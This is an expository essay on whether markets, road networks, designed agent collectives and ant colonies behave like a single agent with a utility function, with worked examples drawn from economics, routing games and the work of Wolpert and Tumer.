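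Sandomirskiy and Ushchev say it is fair to conclude that Gorman's representative almost never exists. If preferences are homothetic, it exists only when everyone has the same ones. They add that Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv reached a similar negative result in 2018 with a modified version of Gorman's idea. Applied economists often assume a representative consumer anyway. This makes their models easier to solve, but the assumption then has no basis in how individuals behave.

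Even a representative consumer who predicts purchases perfectly may be a poor guide to whether people are better off. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example in which buyers have 3 coins between them and always spend 1 on the first good and 2 on the second. A tariff raises the price of the first good from 1 to 32 and lowers the price of the second from 64 to 32. If everyone has the same tastes as the representative consumer, the change is as bad for them as losing 1.5 of the 3 coins at the old prices. If instead one person spends 2 coins only on the second good and another spends 1 coin only on the first, the person buying the second good gains the equivalent of 2 coins, because its price has halved, while the other loses almost 1. Total demand is the same in both cases, but the buyers together lose the equivalent of 1.5 coins in the first and gain just over 1 in the second.

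They also prove that, on this measure, the representative consumer's utility gives the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the market's demand. They suggest this is one reason recent studies have found such low gains from international trade. We can therefore be wrong about what a market's members want even when we use a utility function that correctly predicts what the market will buy.

### When prices change incomes

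Eisenberg's result requires fixed incomes, but most people earn money by selling something whose price can change. Suppose Alice grows all 100 peppers and Bob grows all 100 mushrooms. To make the effect easy to see, we also change their tastes. Alice now uses peppers and mushrooms only in the ratio 2 to 1, and Bob only in the ratio 1 to 2. Mushrooms always cost one coin.

| Price of a pepper | Alice wants to buy | Bob wants to buy | Market total |
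|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 peppers, 33.3 mushrooms | 33.3 peppers, 66.7 mushrooms | 100 peppers, 100 mushrooms |
| 2 | 80 peppers, 40 mushrooms | 25 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 105 peppers, 90 mushrooms |

Alice and Bob each choose consistently, but no single buyer who always wants more of both goods could make their combined choices. At the first prices, the buyer would have 200 coins and take 100 of each good, although 105 peppers and 90 mushrooms would cost only 195. At the second prices, the buyer would have 300 coins and take 105 peppers and 90 mushrooms, although 100 of each would cost exactly 300. The first choice implies that the buyer prefers 100 of each, while the second implies that the buyer likes 105 peppers and 90 mushrooms at least as much.

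The contradiction arises because the traders' incomes change. When peppers become more expensive, Alice's share of total income rises from one half to two thirds, and she likes peppers more than Bob does. If their incomes stayed equal at the second prices, Alice and Bob would together buy 97.5 peppers and 105 mushrooms. These would have cost 202.5 coins at the first prices, more than a buyer with 200 coins could afford, so the contradiction would disappear. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev report a common view among economists that such changes in income do more than differences in taste to prevent a market from behaving like one consumer.

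The higher price also does not reduce demand. At 2 coins the traders want 105 peppers and own 100. The shortage persists at every higher price, so Heylighen's control loop fails in this market.

In 1973 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that few general restrictions apply to the excess demand of such a market, which is what the traders want to hold minus what they own. Excess demand must change without jumps as prices change, and it must depend only on relative prices. Its total value must be zero, since each person's purchases cost exactly what that person earns. As long as no price gets too close to zero, any pattern that meets these conditions is the excess demand of some market of rational traders, with no more traders than goods.

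The theorem therefore leaves almost everything else open. There may be several prices at which supply equals demand, and a small disturbance may push the market away from any of them. The theorem doesn't show that real markets behave this way, because it lets us choose the traders' tastes and possessions freely. But someone who claims a market acts like one consumer must support the claim with facts about who owns what and who wants what, since it doesn't follow from the assumption that each trader is rational.

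Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, every competitive equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Traders who gain little utility from an extra coin get a high weight, so the rich generally count for more. With their original logarithmic utilities, Alice's and Bob's weights are their shares of wealth, s and 1 − s. If s is 0.9, the sum is highest when Alice has 94.7 peppers and 81.8 mushrooms, as in the first table.

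We can calculate these weights only when we know the distribution of income at the equilibrium, and they may change if prices do. An economist who chooses new weights for each day's equilibrium will always find that the market maximised something, but can't predict what it will do next without a reason for the weights to stay the same.

One possible reason is redistribution. Paul Samuelson considered a household whose members share their incomes to get the most welfare for the household as a whole. When peppers become expensive, Alice passes some of her earnings to Bob. Under mild assumptions, the household behaves like a single consumer. Strangers in a market don't share their incomes, but they might have reasons to make agreements with a similar effect.

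### Gains that vetoes throw away

Alice and Bob can lose out if they judge each offer separately. Suppose the visitor proposes two deals. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accept both, Alice gains 2 peppers overall and Bob has what he started with. She can then give him 1 pepper, so each gains 1 pepper.

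Able traders who wanted more peppers would surely find that arrangement, or a better one. They could succeed even if the visitor forbade gifts. Suppose the visitor will toss a coin and offer either "Alice gains a million coins and Bob loses one" or "Bob gains a million coins and Alice loses one". If they waited until after the toss to decide, the trader who stood to lose a coin would veto the offer, but if they talk beforehand, they can agree to accept whichever offer comes. On this view, a market's preferences have gaps only because its traders haven't finished negotiating, and sufficiently able traders would together act like one agent with a utility function over who owns what.

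Alice's and Bob's separate utilities don't determine which function they jointly maximise. Alice could keep 1.9 of the 2 spare peppers and Bob would still be better off than if he had vetoed the deal. They need a shared idea of a fair division, just as two merging agents have to settle on weights.

John Wentworth and David Lorell turn this reasoning into a general argument against incomplete preferences. They hold that a system with gaps in its preferences will pursue plans that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that its members could do better by signing a contract that fills the gaps. The shared pizza shows how such a contract works. Suppose Alice and Bob have a 25 per cent chance of starting with mushroom and a 75 per cent chance of starting with anchovy. They will get one offer, to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they refuse either swap.

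Before they know which pizza they have, Alice could promise not to veto the swap to anchovy in return for Bob's promise not to veto the swap to pepperoni. But Bob's veto is likely to matter three times as often as hers, so this contract is bad for him. They can fix that by rolling a die when they sign. Bob gives up his veto only if the die shows 1 or 2.

| | Vetoes | Both give up their vetoes | Bob gives up his with a chance of 1/3 |
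|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mushroom | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of anchovy | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of pepperoni | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Alice's expected utility | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Bob's expected utility | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

The third column has the same chance of anchovy as the first, but replaces a 25 per cent chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. Both traders prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both will sign.

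After the roll, a utility function can describe the pair's choices among these three toppings. If Bob has given up his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. Otherwise pepperoni and anchovy both rank above mushroom, and the lack of a preference between them can count as a tie. The harmful pattern in the argument occurs when the system ranks two options but can't compare a third with either. Wherever this happens, the members can look for a contract that removes the pattern. If none remains, one utility function fits all the preferences.

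Economists who deny that markets have a utility function need to explain why brokers have not already created one. If contracts of this kind would make everyone better off, a broker could arrange them and keep part of the gain, so we should expect someone to have done so.

### Avoiding waste without filling the gaps

The argument assumes that a system with gaps in its preferences decides by veto, one offer at a time. Elliott Thornley objects that such a system can choose in other ways. He had already criticised the money-pump argument for completeness in *There are no coherence theorems*.

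In the pizza example, a different rule of choice can prevent the waste. Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it can swap this for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, Alice blocks the first swap and they stay with mushroom. Suppose instead that they compare whole sequences of swaps, and reject a sequence if another available one would be at least as good for both and better for at least one. They will then reject staying with mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both. The rule allows them to end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, so the gap between those two remains.

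That answer works well for a single agent with gaps in its preferences, but less well for two people. Once they have anchovy, Bob would like to stop, and the rule allows it. Alice would then be worse off than if she had vetoed the first swap. She will agree to that swap only if she can rely on Bob to make the second, so the rule needs something like a contract after all.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies to Wentworth and Lorell with formal results. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposes a way of choosing without them. An agent first eliminates any option that is worse than another. It then eliminates any remaining option that is exactly as good as one it has already eliminated. For example, suppose tea is better than coffee, coffee is exactly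 as good as cocoa, and the agent can't compare cocoa with tea. The agent eliminates coffee and then cocoa, although neither of the other drinks is better than cocoa.

The formal results apply this idea to plans. At each point, the agent picks a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan would have beaten earlier. An agent that follows this rule is never forced into a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. This holds if the agent chooses the best-looking plan at each step and knows what will follow. It also holds under uncertainty if the agent reasons backwards from what it will do later.

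*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that an agent's preferences can stay incomplete even as each choice between incomparable options commits it a little further. Its example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but the essay argues that its preferences have not changed, and it could just as well have gone the other way. The essay also proves that unforeseen options can fill only some of the gaps in an agent's preferences. If the mule later discovers better hay and better water, its choice between the best of each remains arbitrary.

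In a comment on the essay, Wentworth objects that this describes how the gaps disappear but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it acts from then on as if its preferences were complete. The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. For that purpose, Wentworth cares more about what the system will actually do than about what it might have done.

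Both descriptions can be true of a collective's choices. If we can watch the mule only once, a utility function that puts hay first will fit everything it does. If we return it to the starting point several times, it may sometimes choose hay and sometimes water, which would count against that function. Nobody can rerun a real market, but an economist can look for similar markets that settled into different arrangements.

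The randomised contract never gives the pair a pizza that both prefer to the one they would have had without it. Either the pizza is the same, or mushroom becomes anchovy, or anchovy becomes pepperoni, and one trader or the other would have vetoed each swap. The contract improves only the chances, so the question is whether that is enough. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses this kind of conflict and argues that it is. According to the paper, anyone who can get the same probabilities of better outcomes is rationally required to prefer that gamble, even if no particular outcome can be ranked above the one it replaces.

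Alice and Bob don't need to settle this, because each has complete preferences and calculates that signing is worthwhile. The principle matters for a system that has gaps in its preferences and no members, such as the mule. The case for filling the gaps is therefore stronger for a market than for a single agent, provided the traders can make the contract work.

### What the contracts require

Alice and Bob both want to sign before they know which pizza they will get, but one of them will want to withdraw afterwards. Alice would rather keep the mushroom pizza if they start with it, and Bob would rather keep the anchovy if they start with that and the die has gone against him. So each needs to be sure that the other can't go back on the agreement, and both need to trust the die. It is also strange that they look ahead when they sign but consider only the current offer when they trade. The argument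 fits better when a designer or natural selection has set the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance.

They also need to hold similar beliefs. Suppose Alice still thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of starting with mushroom, but Bob thinks it is only 5 per cent. If Alice gives up her veto for certain, she needs Bob to give up his with a probability of at least one sixth (about 0.167). Bob expects to gain almost nothing from Alice's promise, so he will accept a probability of at most about 0.105. Making Alice's promise uncertain as well lowers both limits in the same proportion, so no contract of this form suits them both. They might do better by betting on which pizza will arrive, but that would be a different contract, which would also need to be enforced.

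Finally, each trader must gain more from the agreement than they lose by negotiating it. Under the randomised contract, Alice and Bob each gain 0.25 units of expected utility. If either of them would lose more than that by negotiating, keeping their vetoes isn't wasteful. Negotiating quickly gets harder as the number of traders grows. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, and an agreement between one pair can change prices for everyone else. A contract must also cover offers that nobody has thought of yet, and people who will join the market later can't sign it now.

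Real markets contain many partial contracts of this kind. Insurance moves income between people when a house burns down, and partners in a firm agree in advance how to divide profits. Each agreement closes some gaps and makes the market depend less on its past. But an insurer that covers fires may not cover a fall in the price of peppers, and an uninsured fall still changes who is rich and what the market will buy next.

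## Drivers and data packets on a shared network

When drivers choose between roads, their combined choices often minimise a single function, even though they don't negotiate contracts as traders must to bring a market closer to having one utility function. We can write this function down before anyone sets out, but it is usually not the one the drivers would choose together.

The English economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920 using two roads. In the usual modern version, the first road always takes one hour, and the second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. As long as anyone remains on the first road, x is below 1 and the second road is quicker, so drivers switch to it. They stop switching when everyone is on the second road and every journey takes one hour.

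If the drivers split evenly, half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. Nobody would be worse off than before. But the split would not last, because each driver on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching.

The average travel time is T = x² + (1 − x), since a fraction x of the drivers take x hours and the rest take 1 hour. Its slope is 2x − 1, so it is lowest at x = 1/2. The traffic instead minimises P = x²/2 + (1 − x). The slope of P is x − 1, which is the time on the x-hour road minus the time on the 1-hour road, so P falls whenever drivers switch to save time.

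| Fraction on the second road | P | Average travel time T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

P also predicts what drivers will do when the roads change. If a new surface cuts the travel time on the first road to 0.8 hours, P becomes x²/2 + 0.8(1 − x), which is lowest when 80 per cent of drivers take the second road. The average travel time would be lowest when 40 per cent do. Counting cars can therefore show which function the traffic minimises. The possible outcomes, defined by the share of drivers on each road, were fixed beforehand.

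### A toll that changes the function

A toll can make the two functions agree. Suppose a small extra fraction d of the drivers joins the second road. Their own journeys add xd to the total travel time. They also slow the road by d hours for the fraction x already on it, which adds another xd. The newcomers notice only the time their own journeys take.

If the town charges each driver on the second road the money value of x hours, using that road costs the equivalent of 2x hours instead of x. Drivers now settle where 2x = 1, an even split between the roads. The function they now minimise is x² + (1 − x), which is the average travel time. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives the general rule. If a road takes ℓ(x) hours with traffic x, the toll should be x times the rate at which ℓ rises with traffic. As long as each road's total travel time curves upwards as traffic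 grows, these tolls lead selfish drivers to the lowest possible total travel time.

The toll alone does not make the drivers better off. Those on the first road drive for an hour, and those on the second drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, so everyone is as well off as before. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per driver, averaged over both roads. The drivers benefit only if the town gives the money back or spends it on something they want.

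This calculation also assumes that everyone values an hour equally. If Ann would pay 30 coins to save an hour and Bob would pay 10, the split that minimises the hours lost may not minimise their money value. The town then has to decide how to compare Ann's time with Bob's, much as two merging agents have to choose weights.

### Games with a potential function

In 1973 the game theorist Robert Rosenthal showed that a function like P exists for any number of drivers on any network where the travel time on each road depends only on how many drivers use it. The function adds up each road's travel time with one driver, with two, and so on up to the actual number, and then adds these sums for all the roads. If a driver leaves a road with five drivers for a road with two, the total loses the first road's time with five drivers and gains the second road's time with three. These are the driver's old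 and new travel times, so the total falls by exactly what the driver saves.

If drivers switch routes one at a time, and only to save time, the traffic must eventually settle. Every switch lowers the function, so no assignment of drivers to routes can recur, and there are only finitely many assignments. The switching therefore ends at a Nash equilibrium, an assignment in which no driver can save time by switching alone.

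Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalised the idea in 1996. In a potential game, a single function changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their move. To test for such a function, we let one player change their move, then a second player, then the first changes back, then the second changes back. We add up the mover's gain at each step. A potential function exists if and only if the sum is zero for every such loop. This is the same test as for small trades round a square, except that the gains belong to different people.

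Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between two roads and start on the same one. In the first column of figures below, both drive cars, and sharing a road delays each of them by a minute. In the second, Bob drives a lorry, so sharing a road delays Alice by three minutes and Bob by one. In the third, Alice wants to avoid Bob and Bob wants to follow her.

| Step | Two cars | Car and lorry | Bob follows Alice |
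|---|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the shared road | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Bob joins her | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Alice goes back | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Bob goes back | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of the movers' gains | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only the two cars have an exact potential function. Alice and the lorry still settle on separate roads because both prefer that, and a function that records only whether they share a road falls whenever either makes an improving move. When Bob follows Alice, even this weaker kind of function doesn't exist, because every step round the loop benefits whoever takes it.

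For large numbers of drivers, the condition is that extra traffic on road A delays road B as much as extra traffic on B delays A. This holds if each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic, because both effects are then zero. A junction where a side road gives way to a main road breaks the condition, because main-road traffic delays the side road but side-road traffic hardly delays the main road. Traffic there may still settle, but Rosenthal's function no longer explains why.

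Whether a collective has a potential function therefore depends on how its members affect each other, and many will lack one. Where one exists, it is more informative than the weighted sum that a market equilibrium maximises, because we can calculate it from the roads' travel times without knowing the equilibrium first.

### What selfish routing costs

In Pigou's example, selfish drivers average 1 hour when they could average 45 minutes, a ratio of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic, provided each driver is a negligible share of the total traffic.

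Their proof adds the traffic in two halves. Call the total travel time of the selfish drivers C, and suppose that at first only half the drivers on each route set out. Each road then has half its traffic, and its travel time is at least half what it was, so the total is at least C/4. With delays of this kind, the selfish pattern at half strength is the best way to route half the drivers. Adding a driver to a route at this point increases the total by exactly the time each selfish driver on that route took at full traffic. The second half of the drivers therefore adds at least C/2 however we route them, and the total cannot fall below 3C/4. In Pigou's example, C is 1. Half the drivers on the second road take half an hour each, for a total of 0.25, and each further driver adds an hour, for another 0.5.

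If every road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, P is half the total travel time. The drivers therefore minimise both, and a planner could not reduce the total further. The conflict in Pigou's example arises because one road slows with traffic and the other does not.

When delays rise more steeply, there is no limit to how many times longer selfish drivers can take than they would under the best plan. Suppose the second road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it is fast until it is almost full. Selfish drivers still all use it and take an hour. The best plan puts 79 per cent of them on it and the rest on the slow road, for an average of 17 minutes. Higher powers bring the best average as close to zero as we like. Roughgarden and Tardos found a different guarantee that covers such cases: selfish drivers never take longer in total than the best plan would take with twice as many drivers.

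Individual drivers who each noticeably slow the others can do worse than a smooth flow. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, gives the worst ratio for the same simple kind of delay as 4/3 for a smooth flow and 5/2 for individual drivers. Four drivers travelling between three towns, U, V and W, are enough to reach 5/2. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each take as many hours as there are drivers on them, and the roads from V and W back to U take no time.

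| Journey | Hours if all four go direct | Hours if all four go through the third town | Hours if only this driver then switches to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| U to W | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| V to W | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| W to V | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The drivers take 4 hours in total if they all go direct and 10 if they all make the detour. Both arrangements are equilibria, since nobody can save time by switching alone. Rosenthal's function is 4 in the first and 8 in the second. Their switches reduce this function, but the drivers can still settle at the higher value, depending on where they started. This path dependence does not arise with a smooth flow, because every equilibrium then has the same total travel time.

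### When a new road slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road can make every driver's journey longer. In a common example, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes n/100 minutes with n drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and second on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

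The town then builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try this takes about 40 minutes. Others follow, because a narrow stretch never takes more than 40 minutes and so is always faster than a wide one. In the end all 4,000 drivers use both narrow stretches and take 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics group at Heidelberg University, checks that no driver has a reason to switch back, since anyone who returned to an old route alone would take 85 minutes.

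Rosenthal's function falls from about 220,000 to about 160,000 when the traffic changes, while the total travel time rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000. If we treat the function as the collective's own ranking, with lower values ranked higher, the new pattern ranks above the old one, although all 4,000 drivers prefer the old one. Harsanyi's weighted sum can't produce this ranking, because it must rank an option higher when everyone prefers it. A collective's choices can therefore fit a single function perfectly even when every member prefers a different outcome.

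A planner who minimised total travel time would send only 500 drivers over the new link. They would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of just under 65. This is the lowest possible total, but most drivers would take two and a half minutes longer than before the town built the link. So even total travel time is not obviously the function the drivers would choose.

The effect does not depend on anyone's intelligence, because it also occurs in a mechanical device. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a weight hanging from two springs joined end to end by a string, with two slack strings as a backup. Cutting the middle string makes the weight rise, because the springs now share the load side by side instead of each carrying all of it. The same equations describe the device and the roads, with force in place of traffic and length in place of travel time. The 4/3 bound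 also applies, so no choice of cuts can reduce the weight's distance from the support by more than a quarter.

### Choosing the members' aims

A toll adds to the incentives drivers already have. The designer of a computer network has more freedom, because a router, a machine that forwards small packets of data, has no preferences of its own. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, examined how to use that freedom. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) starts from a world utility G, which scores the possible histories of the whole system. Each agent learns by trial and error to increase a private utility. The designer has to choose private utilities that lead to a high value of G, without a detailed model of the system.

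Choosing private utilities that add up to G does not ensure that agents pursuing them will maximise G. In Pigou's example, total travel time is the sum of the drivers' own travel times, yet drivers who each reduce their own time bring the total to its highest possible value.

Wolpert and Tumer instead require the system to be *factored*, meaning that a change by one agent alone raises that agent's private utility if and only if it raises G. As in a potential game, G is then a potential function for the agents' private utilities, at least in the weaker sense that it rises with every improving move.

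Giving every agent G itself as its private utility makes the system factored. A second way is the *wonderful life utility*, named after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have been like without him. An agent's private utility is then the world utility minus the world utility with that agent's contribution removed:

private utility = G(everything) − G(everything except this agent's contribution)

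This private utility is factored because its second term leaves out the agent's contribution, so nothing the agent does can change that term. Any change the agent makes therefore alters its private utility and G by the same amount.

The formula reproduces the toll when applied to Pigou's roads. Suppose there are 100 drivers, the second road takes n/100 hours with n drivers on it, and G is minus the total travel time. Removing one driver from the second road reduces the total time spent on it from n²/100 to (n − 1)²/100 hours, so that driver adds (2n − 1)/100 hours to the total. A driver on the first road adds 1 hour. The fiftieth driver to join the second road adds 0.99 hours and the fifty-first would add 1.01, so drivers with this private utility split evenly, with 50 on each road.

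The designer sets the agent's contribution to zero and leaves the rest of the record as it was. Unlike the film's story, this does not require predicting how everyone else would have behaved if the agent had never existed. But the contribution has to include everything the agent's action affected, including later events. If a packet sent now creates a queue that delays other packets a minute later, the removed part must include that delay, or the second term will still depend on the agent.

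### Why the difference is easier to learn from

G and the wonderful life utility reward the same moves, but an agent that learns by trial and error can identify those moves much faster using the wonderful life utility. In engineering, the credit-assignment problem is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result.

Suppose a router's better choice reduces the network's total delay by 1 unit, while the other routers' choices make the total vary by about 100 units between trials. If the designer bases the router's reward on the total delay, the router needs about 10,000 trials before the random variation in its average reward shrinks to 1 unit. Subtracting the delay the network would have had without the router cancels most of the variation caused by the others. If the difference varies by only 5 units, about 25 trials are enough.

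In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer measured the difference with a simulated bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to attend. A night with y visitors adds y × e^(−y/6) to the world utility. This contribution is highest at six visitors and falls as the bar becomes more crowded. The agents all used the same learning method, and the experiment compared three rewards: the world utility, the wonderful life utility, and an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended.

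Agents with the wonderful life utility and agents with the world utility both eventually reached the best possible result, but those with the world utility took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a variant where only one night counted, they took five times as long. The wonderful life utility also requires less information, since each agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

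The equal shares add up to the world utility, but agents rewarded with them did badly. After 2,000 weeks in a typical run, these agents had spread themselves evenly over the week, about 24 a night, and the average world reward was 3.25. It was 6.01 when agents were rewarded with the world utility, and 13.05 when they were rewarded with the wonderful life utility.

### Routing packets

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, tested the theory on simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers. Packets entered at fixed rates, the delay at each router rose with its recent load, and the world utility was minus the total delay. They compared the results with those of an ideal version of the usual method, in which every router knows the current load everywhere and sends its packets along the path with the least delay for them. Like the drivers, these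 routers ignore the delay they cause to other traffic.

The learning routers used a rough form of the wonderful life utility, which compared the total cost with the cost after removing all traffic bound for the same destination. They estimated the effect of each option by looking up the most similar past situation. One of the test networks had the same structure as Braess's roads, and the table gives the average cost per packet on that network over 20 runs.

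| Load | Shortest path, no link | Shortest path, with link | Learning routers, no link | Learning routers, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The new link helped both methods when traffic was light. At a load of 3, it still helped the learning routers but harmed the shortest-path routers. At a load of 4, it raised the routing cost by 21 per cent for the shortest-path routers and by less than 2 per cent for the learning routers. Across the networks tested, Wolpert and Tumer report costs up to 32 per cent higher with shortest-path routing than with learning.

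These figures are better evidence for the choice of private utility than for the learning. In the main experiments, the learner made only some of the decisions. A second program, which had data on every load in the network and calculated the private utility directly, made the rest. The setting that divided decisions between them was at its halfway point. Without this help, the learning routers only equalled the shortest-path method on the network in the table, and did worse than it on the largest network, where many routers had several options. On the other two networks, a little help was enough. The claim that learning routers outperform their rivals with less information is therefore only partly true.

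Even a program that knows all the current loads may not minimise cost over time, because the route with the lowest cost for all current traffic may leave queues that raise the cost of later traffic. Wolpert and Tumer left these later effects out of the private utility so that each router could get its reward immediately. Their system was therefore not exactly factored with respect to long-run cost.

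### Combining faulty instruments

A different test involved choosing among faulty measuring devices. Suppose three thermometers read 0.5 degrees too high, 0.3 too low and 0.1 too low. The best thermometer is off by 0.1, but the average of all three is off by only 0.03 because the errors partly cancel. With 100 devices, there are too many subsets to try them all.

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each device an agent that decided whether to include it in the subset. They generated 20 sets of 100 devices and ran each set 50 times, with 200 steps per run. Agents rewarded with the world utility learned poorly. A simple search that tried new subsets and kept any improvement did better.

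The best results came from the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the average value of G over all the moves the agent could have made, instead of the value with the agent removed. This average does not depend on which move the agent makes, so the two-line proof also works here. The advantage over simple search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

The wonderful life utility did not show the same growth. As the number of devices increased, its results improved at about the same rate as those of agents choosing at random. A factored utility gives agents the right incentives, but how fast they learn depends on what the designer subtracts. The best choice for a bar or a network may not be the best for a box of thermometers.

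### What the designer has to supply

All these results start with a world utility that somebody specified. That is easy in a simulated network, but a national economy contains no such function, as Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge. An observer can choose average economic output as the economy's world utility and then ask how well people's private aims serve it, but the same people making the same trades would score badly on other functions, and worst of all on minus economic output. We can use the theory to judge whether a collective is well arranged for a given aim, but not to find out which aim it has.

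The design also does not guarantee the best outcome. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, points out that an equilibrium of a factored system is a maximum of G only with respect to changes by one agent at a time. Suppose the four drivers between the three towns each have the wonderful life utility, with G as minus their total travel time, and all start by making a detour. If the driver from U to V switches to the direct road, the total rises from 10 hours to 11. If the driver from V to W switches, it stays at 10. No single switch reduces the total, although four switches together would bring it down to 4. Drivers who switch only when it reduces the total will therefore keep making detours, although they could get out of this equilibrium if they were also willing to make switches that leave the total unchanged.

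Members must also keep the aims they are given. In the simulated bar, the best result for the world utility put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 together on the seventh. The packed night was almost worthless, but any agent that left it for a better night would have made the new night slightly too crowded. The simulated agents had no other aims, but 132 people would not keep spending their evenings in a packed bar to maximise the world utility.

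Wolpert and Tumer say that a designer of artificial agents controls their entire "psychology", whereas an anti-trust law can only add incentives to the aims people already have. This difference matters when a town wants to charge drivers for the delay they cause. The town has to know what delay costs each of the other drivers, and people who expect a reward for reporting a high value for their time will exaggerate.

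The same problem can arise among machines if they have different owners. On Pigou's roads, total travel time is lowest when half the traffic takes the slow route. A company that owned a router on a similar network could reprogram it to send the company's own packets by the fast route. Those packets would arrive in a little over half the time the slow route takes, and the added delay would fall mostly on other companies. If every owner did the same, the network would again minimise P.

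## An ant colony choosing a nest

Nobody sets the aims of the ants in a colony, but an experimenter can offer the colony a choice and see what it picks. Many of these experiments use *Temnothorax*, a genus of small ants that nest in rock crevices and hollow acorns. The colonies in one well-known test had 50 to 200 ants each, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* (2009). If someone destroys their nest, the ants usually move to a new one within hours, carrying their brood.

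Scouts begin the move by searching for cavities and inspecting them. A scout that accepts a site returns to the old nest and slowly leads a second ant to the site, which biologists call a tandem run. The second ant inspects the site herself and may then lead others. Scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor site than to a good one, so ants gather faster at the good one. Once a scout meets enough nestmates at a site (the quorum), she stops leading ants and starts carrying them, which is quicker. *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* (Pratt, 2005) notes that, in models of one species, the colony chooses the best site because of the scouts' delays, and the quorum amplifies their effect.

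A small difference in delay can decide which nest the colony chooses. Suppose two scouts each find a different nest at the same moment, the number of ants doubles every 20 minutes at the good nest and every 40 minutes at the poor one, and the quorum is 16. The good nest reaches its quorum after 80 minutes, when the poor nest has only four ants. Ants then start carrying others to the good nest, although perhaps no ant has seen both. Pratt found that colonies reject a mediocre nest when a good one is available, but accept a nest of the same design when the alternative is worse.

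Colonies can also trade one feature of a nest against another. *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics* (Sulis, 2023) describes experiments in which Nigel Franks and his colleagues offered colonies pairs of nests that differed in brightness, height and width of entrance. The colonies' choices were transitive and seemed to follow a weighted sum of the features, which is a utility function over nests. If darkness is worth 4 points, a high ceiling 2 and a narrow entrance 1, a dark nest with a low ceiling and a wide entrance beats a bright nest with a high ceiling and a narrow entrance by 4 points to 3. These weights rank all eight combinations of the features, so they predict the colony's choice for each of the 28 possible pairs.

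### Decoy nests

A harder test adds a decoy, a third nest that is clearly worse than one of the other two. The ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. Nest A is dark and has an entrance of average width, while nest B is bright and has a narrow entrance, so each is better in one respect. A decoy for A is just as dark as A but has a wide entrance, which makes it clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. If fixed scores determine the choice between A and B, adding the decoy should not change that choice. This is the version of Arrow's independence condition for a single chooser.

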